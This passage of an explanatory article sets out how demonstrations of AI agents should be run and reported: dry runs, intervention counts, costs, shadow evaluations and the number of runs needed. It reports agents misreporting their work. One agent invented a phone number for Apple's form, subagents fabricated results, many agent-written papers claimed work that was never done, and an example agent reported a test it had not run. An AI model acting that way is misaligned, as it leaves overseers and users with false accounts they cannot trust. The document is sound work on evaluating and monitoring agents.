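Arguments about Anthropic's motives cannot establish how many flaws were real. Some critics suspected that the company was advertising a model it was not ready to sell. Others replied that companies rarely advertise a product by publishing long accounts of its dangers and their own mistakes. Benchmarks could not settle the question either. Kapoor and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that Mythos "saturates" many of its most objectively scored tests, meaning its scores were already close to the maximum.

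Evidence from other organisations better supported the company's case. Later in April, Mozilla announced that a new version of Firefox fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had helped find. Firefox's code is public, so outsiders can inspect the repairs. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had private access to the model, reported that Mythos completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, however. The institute could publish the number of attempts without giving attackers any useful detail.

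### What the rules require

Most agent developers publish little about their safety tests. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, an academic review of 30 prominent agents, found no published results from internal safety testing for 25 and no information about third-party testing for 23. Some developers may have run tests without publishing the results. The index covers safety more than capability, so it doesn't show how many developers would share the logs of a demonstration.

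New rules add reporting and evaluation requirements, mainly for the developers of the most powerful models. Under the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that sign the safety chapter send detailed reports on their riskiest models to the EU's AI Office, so officials see much more than the public does. These companies must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. In the United States, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic.

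A California law in force since January 2026 requires large developers to publish summaries of how they assessed catastrophic risks from a new model, and how far outside evaluators were involved. They may remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

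These rules deal with serious risks rather than claims about ordinary programming, so none of them would have required Cognition to publish Devin's trajectory or Google to publish its prompt. A presenter could still voluntarily follow California's approach to redactions by listing in a few sentences what is missing and why, and storing the original so that an evaluator could later compare it with the published version.

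## How should a demonstration be run and reported?

A presenter can list what is missing from a log only if somebody recorded it. Most of the gaps in the evidence for Devin's Upwork job and Google's operating system would have been easy to prevent before the runs but are hard to fill now. The table fits Kapoor and colleagues' six recommendations for running open-world evaluations into a longer procedure, in the order a presenter would follow it.

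| Step | Error it prevents | Recommendation by Kapoor and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the claim and what counts as success | Redefining success after seeing the result | Specify what the evaluation measures |
| 2. Fix the task and the stopping rule | Switching to an easier task, or running until something works | None |
| 3. Make dry runs and count them | Faults in the set-up that spoil the result; practice that nobody mentions | Run dry runs first |
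| 4. Log everything and watch the run | Missing a shortcut, or noticing harm too late | Analyse logs; monitor in real time |
| 5. Define and record interventions | Crediting the agent with people's work | Document interventions |
| 6. Report every attempt and its cost | Passing off the best run as a typical one | Report cost |
| 7. Release the artefacts | Readers having to trust a summary | Release logs |
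| 8. Let someone else judge the result | Presenters marking their own work | None |

A company selling a product needs a strict stopping rule, but researchers looking for the upper limit of what agents can do may not.

The recommendations draw partly on the group's own experiment, in which an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw.

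### Before the run

Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know whether an agent could handle the bureaucracy of publishing software, such as certificates, a privacy policy and Apple's forms, so they asked it for an app that was easy to build. The run would succeed if the app appeared in the App Store. They would also count human interventions, separating the unavoidable ones from those caused by the agent's limitations.

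That criterion is clear, but it covers only what it includes, so the app met it even though its sound switch does nothing. Kapoor and colleagues think a similar statement of purpose would have prevented some of the argument over the quality of Anthropic's compiler and Cursor's browser.

A stopping rule sets when a run ends and how many runs there will be. The App Store paper gives no limit on how often the agent could resubmit a rejected app. If the agent had needed twenty submissions, readers would have wanted to know whether the team had been willing from the start to allow that many. Apple raised no substantive objections, so the omission did no harm, but this also means the experiment doesn't show how the agent would have dealt with a rejection.

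The team made two dry runs, which exposed several faults in the scaffold. The team ended both before submission to avoid burdening Apple's reviewers. The reported run was therefore the agent's third time through the early steps but its first attempt at submission, the step the team cared about most. The paper does not list the faults, so readers cannot judge how much fixing them contributed to the success.

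A presenter should also report what the agent knew about the test. Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that they were evaluating it and would count unnecessary requests for help. They also told it that it could freely hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs. They reasoned that a capable model would probably recognise a test anyway, and that an agent without clear rules might avoid asking for help it was allowed to have.

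### An invented phone number

The agent built the app, published a privacy policy, filled in the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved the app ten days later. Anyone who looked only at the result would have seen an app in the store and no sign of a problem.

The team had recorded every action, the visible reasoning and the agent's screenshots. These records showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form, using one reserved for fiction. It had asked the team for credentials earlier in the run, so it could have asked for a phone number too. The instruction about unnecessary help may have encouraged it to invent one instead.

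The logs also show that, while waiting for Apple, the agent began passing the status checks to subagents and keeping shorter notes without anyone telling it to. The running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of waiting would have cost $8,400.

Reading logs afterwards cannot stop a false statement from reaching Apple. Kapoor and colleagues checked on their agent once a day, and they now recommend having a second agent watch the first and raise an alarm at once. This will not catch every error, since their scaffold already had a subagent that verified outputs, and it missed the phone number. If an alarm leads someone to stop or correct the agent, that is also an intervention and should be recorded.

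### Five interventions or one?

The paper's abstract says that the agent needed "only a single avoidable manual intervention". People actually stepped in five times.

| What people did | How the team classified it | Another reasonable view |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a security prompt that Apple does not let software approve | Apple's requirement | The same |
| Logged in to the Apple developer account | Apple's requirement | The same |
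| Approved the app's release | Apple's policy | A safeguard that gave the agent no help |
| Restarted OpenClaw after it crashed | Fault in the infrastructure | A failure of the agent, since the scaffold is part of it |
| Told the agent to reuse credentials it could not find | The agent's failure | The same |

The crash is the doubtful case, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they made a judgement call. A crash in other software is irrelevant to whether the model can publish an app. But someone who wants to leave the agent alone for ten days would count it, because the work stops until a person notices. Apple's security prompt would matter to that user too. Before the run, a presenter should therefore write a rule for classifying interventions that suits the claim. They should then publish the whole list of interventions so that readers can apply a different rule.

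The record of a demonstration needs the time, reason and exact words of each intervention, because a count alone can mislead. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) points out that an intervention can change both the agent's later actions and the later occasions for intervening. One early hint might save an agent from four later failures, and a log with that one intervention would then look better than a log with five small ones. Where a task offers many chances to help, the paper proposes choosing at random when to help, so that evaluators can estimate how much the help contributed.

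Even careful researchers can leave out a qualification when they describe a result again. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in their first paper that the agent "did not fully automate" the process, but in a later paper several of them wrote that it had "autonomously built and shipped an iOS app".

### Which price?

The run cost about $991. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had replied, which the agent did every five minutes instead of at OpenClaw's normal interval of 30. Setting up the computer, accounts and logging took another $50 and about eight hours of human work.

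Which of these figures is the right one to quote depends on the reader's purpose. A spammer who wanted to submit thousands of apps would pay for the set-up once and soon fix the wasteful checking, so $25 is closest to the cost per app. A developer with a single app would care more about the eight hours. Kapoor and colleagues reported all the parts separately, so readers can calculate the figure they need.

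They also recommend reporting success relative to effort where possible, for example as a success rate per dollar or as pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k runs. They did not do this for the app because they reported only one full run. But they could have measured how reliably the agent reaches the submit button by running fourteen more builds, each stopping just before submission. Those builds would have cost at most about $350, roughly a third of what the team spent on waiting for Apple.

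Without such a count, the warning that spammers might soon submit apps by the thousand rests on a single success.

Kapoor and colleagues released the full logs, so outsiders can check their classification of the crash or look for anything they missed. A demonstration should include the logs of failed runs too.

### Questions with hidden answers

Apple's outside reviewers were checking an app against store policy, not assessing an agent. Open-ended work such as research needs judges with more expertise. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) worked with researchers who had written two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. An agent received each paper's main question and had to write its own paper. The original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues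 call this a shadow evaluation.

The first question was whether people could control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its internal weights. The second was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data. Claude Opus 4.8, again in OpenClaw, had six days for each, with $3,000 for model calls, additional computing credit and full web access.

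Copying was much harder here because the original authors' findings were neither online nor in the training data. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, agents with web access could find the accepted fix and reproduce it. An agent could still borrow from related public work, but an expert judge is good at noticing this. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, recognised the agent's proposed detector as a version of methods other researchers had already published.

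Naming the question and the judge in advance also limits selection. Other developers have sent AI-written papers to blind peer review, where they can easily submit many papers and mention only those that are accepted. Acceptance also depends partly on luck. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second review. In a shadow evaluation, the same expert reads whatever the agent produces. The organisers could still drop a question that turned out badly, so they too need to report how many questions they started with.

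The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a "reject" and a "strong reject". The agents had handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing set-ups and surveyed the literature, and the reviewers found their first ideas reasonable. But the agents gave up on those ideas after small, weak tests. The agent working on personality had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and then argued that no detector of the intended kind could work, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

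The agents also had an AI reviewer that could see only the finished paper. It never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, and both finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues learned most of this by spending over a hundred hours on the logs, according to their essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They found no sign that the agents had faked results to make a paper more attractive. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the agent in charge caught it each time.

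### Do they meet their own standards?

Reports of failure can be skewed in the opposite direction from a launch video, because a team that expects agents to fail might give them too little time or stop trying too soon. Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias that some members of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Before the runs, they also asked twelve collaborators to record predictions, so nobody could claim afterwards to have foreseen everything. The median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine respondents expected the agents to get stuck in loops of errors they could not resolve, which did not happen.

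The team departed from its plan mostly in ways that favoured the agents. The original deadline was five days, but the team added a sixth after seeing drafts that the agents themselves rated a "weak reject", and it later asked for a more readable rewrite. If a paper had then been accepted, sceptics could fairly have objected that the researchers had changed the stopping rule after seeing the result. Both papers failed despite the extra help, which makes the negative result a little stronger.

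Kirgis and colleagues report their runs and interventions less clearly. They count five runs: two pilots, two main runs and a later rerun with a different model. But they also mention an early pilot with GPT-5.3 Codex, which makes at least six. They say the agents required three interventions, but elsewhere mention providing credentials and setting up the repository. None of this changes the conclusion, but the uncounted pilot would matter if they were reporting a success.

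The team released the reviews but withheld the logs and the agent's paper on the detector, because the human-written paper on the same question was still unpublished. That is a good reason for a delay, but it means outsiders cannot check the case with the lower score. The team could publish the withheld material once the human-written paper is out.

The judges were not fully independent either. They are co-authors of the study, they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. One of them, David Africa, noted beside his review that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", a remark he said he would leave out of a real review. The criticism may be fair, but a reviewer without a competing paper might not have made it. Both papers also had an objective fault, as they exceeded the conference's page limit and would have been rejected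 unread. According to the essay, the team would like people who disagree with them to join the core group for future evaluations.

### Did the scaffold hold the agents back?

An agent can fail because of its scaffold even if the model could do the work. When the twelve collaborators were asked beforehand whether a better scaffold might make a failed run succeed, three said yes and eight said maybe. An outside expert made a similar point in a news report by the journal Nature. According to the report's Chinese republication, 虎嗅网's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), the expert thought the system had too few guardrails and that tighter control of the model would solve some of the problems.

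A bug in OpenClaw forced the team to reset the agent 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and each reset erased some of its memory of the work. But the two runs produced about equally poor papers, which suggests that the resets were not the main cause of the poor quality.

As a further check, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold for its own models. The agent found better data than its predecessor, but again ran experiments that were too small and contributed nothing new. This time it overspent, using up its $3,000 in just over two days. The rerun makes it unlikely that OpenClaw alone explains the failures. But it was a single run on one question, and the team had put less work into adapting Codex than OpenClaw. They report no score from the original authors for the resulting paper.

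Even if we treat the two questions as a random sample, two failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 78%, because an agent with that rate would fail both 5% of the time. The detailed reviews are better evidence than the count, since neither paper came close to acceptance. Still, the essay describes its findings as tentative, while the "can't" in its title is a stronger claim than two cases support. Repeated runs would also help. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 long research tasks and found that results varied substantially from run to run.

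Later studies with newer agents found different results for different kinds of task. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol beat established expert solutions on 86% and 81% of 100 research problems. Each problem came with a working first solution and a score to improve, which is the kind of work agents do best. *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a test closer to a shadow evaluation, in which scientists at American national laboratories supplied unpublished ideas for follow-up research and the conditions a good paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. This larger sample supports the original finding about open-ended research, but suggests that the agents in the two shadow evaluations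 were unusually honest.

### How many runs does a reliability claim need?

A presenter who says that an agent succeeds more than 80% of the time needs a result that is unlikely to be luck. For 95% confidence, an agent with a true success rate of 80% should have no more than a 5% chance of doing at least as well.

If every run succeeds, the chance of n successes in a row at that rate is 0.8^n. Thirteen in a row would happen 5.5% of the time, which is slightly too often. Fourteen would happen 4.4% of the time, so the presenter needs 14 successes in 14 runs. With one failure allowed, the chance of doing at least that well is

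0.8^n + n × 0.2 × 0.8^(n − 1)

The probability first falls below 5% at 22 runs, so 21 successes out of 22 would also be enough. The same method gives the number of runs needed for other claims.

| Claimed success rate | Runs needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| Above 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| Above 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| Above 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |

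The presenter has to choose the number of runs in advance. Suppose she plans 14 runs with no failures allowed, sees one failure, and extends the test to 22 runs, allowing that one failure but no more. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would have a 7% chance of passing at either 14 or 22 runs, so she can no longer claim 95% confidence that the agent's true rate is above 80%.

Good agents will often fail this test too. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 23% chance of succeeding 14 times in a row. An agent that fails the test may therefore still have a success rate above 80%, but the presenter hasn't yet shown it. To support a claim about a kind of task, she should draw a different example at random for each run.

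### When one run costs $20,000

Carlini's compiler cost $20,000, so 14 runs at that price would cost $280,000. Most presenters will run such a project once, and they can still report it well if they claim only that the agent did it once. One success in one run supports, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 5%, and presenters should state that figure next to the headline.

The report should list everything that came before the demonstration, including pilots, abandoned runs and earlier versions of the scaffold, with what each cost. A success on the first full attempt after $500 of testing is much better evidence of what an agent can do than a success after four failures that cost $20,000 each.

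Parts of an expensive run are often cheap to repeat. If the agent saved its work as it went, the presenter can restart it ten times from just before the hardest step and count how often it succeeds. This measures only that step from that saved state, so she cannot report the result as the success rate for the whole project. She can also report progress against spending, such as the share of tests the compiler passed after $5,000, $10,000 and $15,000. A steady rise suggests that the method works. A sudden jump near the end might be due to luck or a human hint, and readers can check the log at that point.

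If a demonstration can't be repeated, the presenter should publish the full log or let an outside evaluator read it, so that someone else can check the result.

### A report on one page

In this invented example, the developer with the calendar program replaces her video with a proper test. A colleague plants 22 date bugs in the program, and the developer gives the agent one run at each.

| Item | Report |
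|---|---|
| Claim | The agent fixes date bugs in our calendar program without help. We planned to claim a success rate above 80% if at least 21 of 22 runs succeeded. |
| Success criterion | The program passes our tests and a second set that the agent never sees, and the judge finds no special rule written just to pass. We posted this on 5 October, the day before the first run. |
| Task | 22 bugs, planted by a colleague. Nobody used them while building or adjusting the agent. |
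| Stopping rule | One run per bug. A run ends when the agent says it has finished, or after 60 minutes. |
| Agent | We name the exact model and publish the scaffold and prompt. The agent had no internet access and no project history. It knew this was a test and that it could ask for help. |
| Dry runs | Three, on other bugs. In the first, the agent found an old fix in the project history, so we removed the history. |
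| Attempts | We started 22 runs and report all of them. |
| Result | 20 successes and 2 failures. One fix broke another feature, and one run reached the time limit. |
| Interventions | One. In run 9 the test computer crashed after 12 minutes and we restarted the agent. We count the run as a success; readers who disagree should count 19. |
| Cost | $44 for the 22 runs, $6 for the dry runs and nine hours of our time. |
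| Log review | Two of us read every log. In run 15 the agent reported testing the year 2100, but it had not done so. The fix was correct. |
| Judge | A programmer at another company, whom we paid a fixed fee. She ran the hidden tests and read every fix. |
| Released | The prompt, scaffold, bugs, fixes, tests and all 25 logs, including the dry runs. We replaced two customers' names with the label "customer name". |
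| What the result supports | The agent fixed 91% of these bugs. With 95% confidence, its success rate on bugs of this kind is at least 74%, so we do not claim more than 80%. We did not test other programs or other kinds of bug. |
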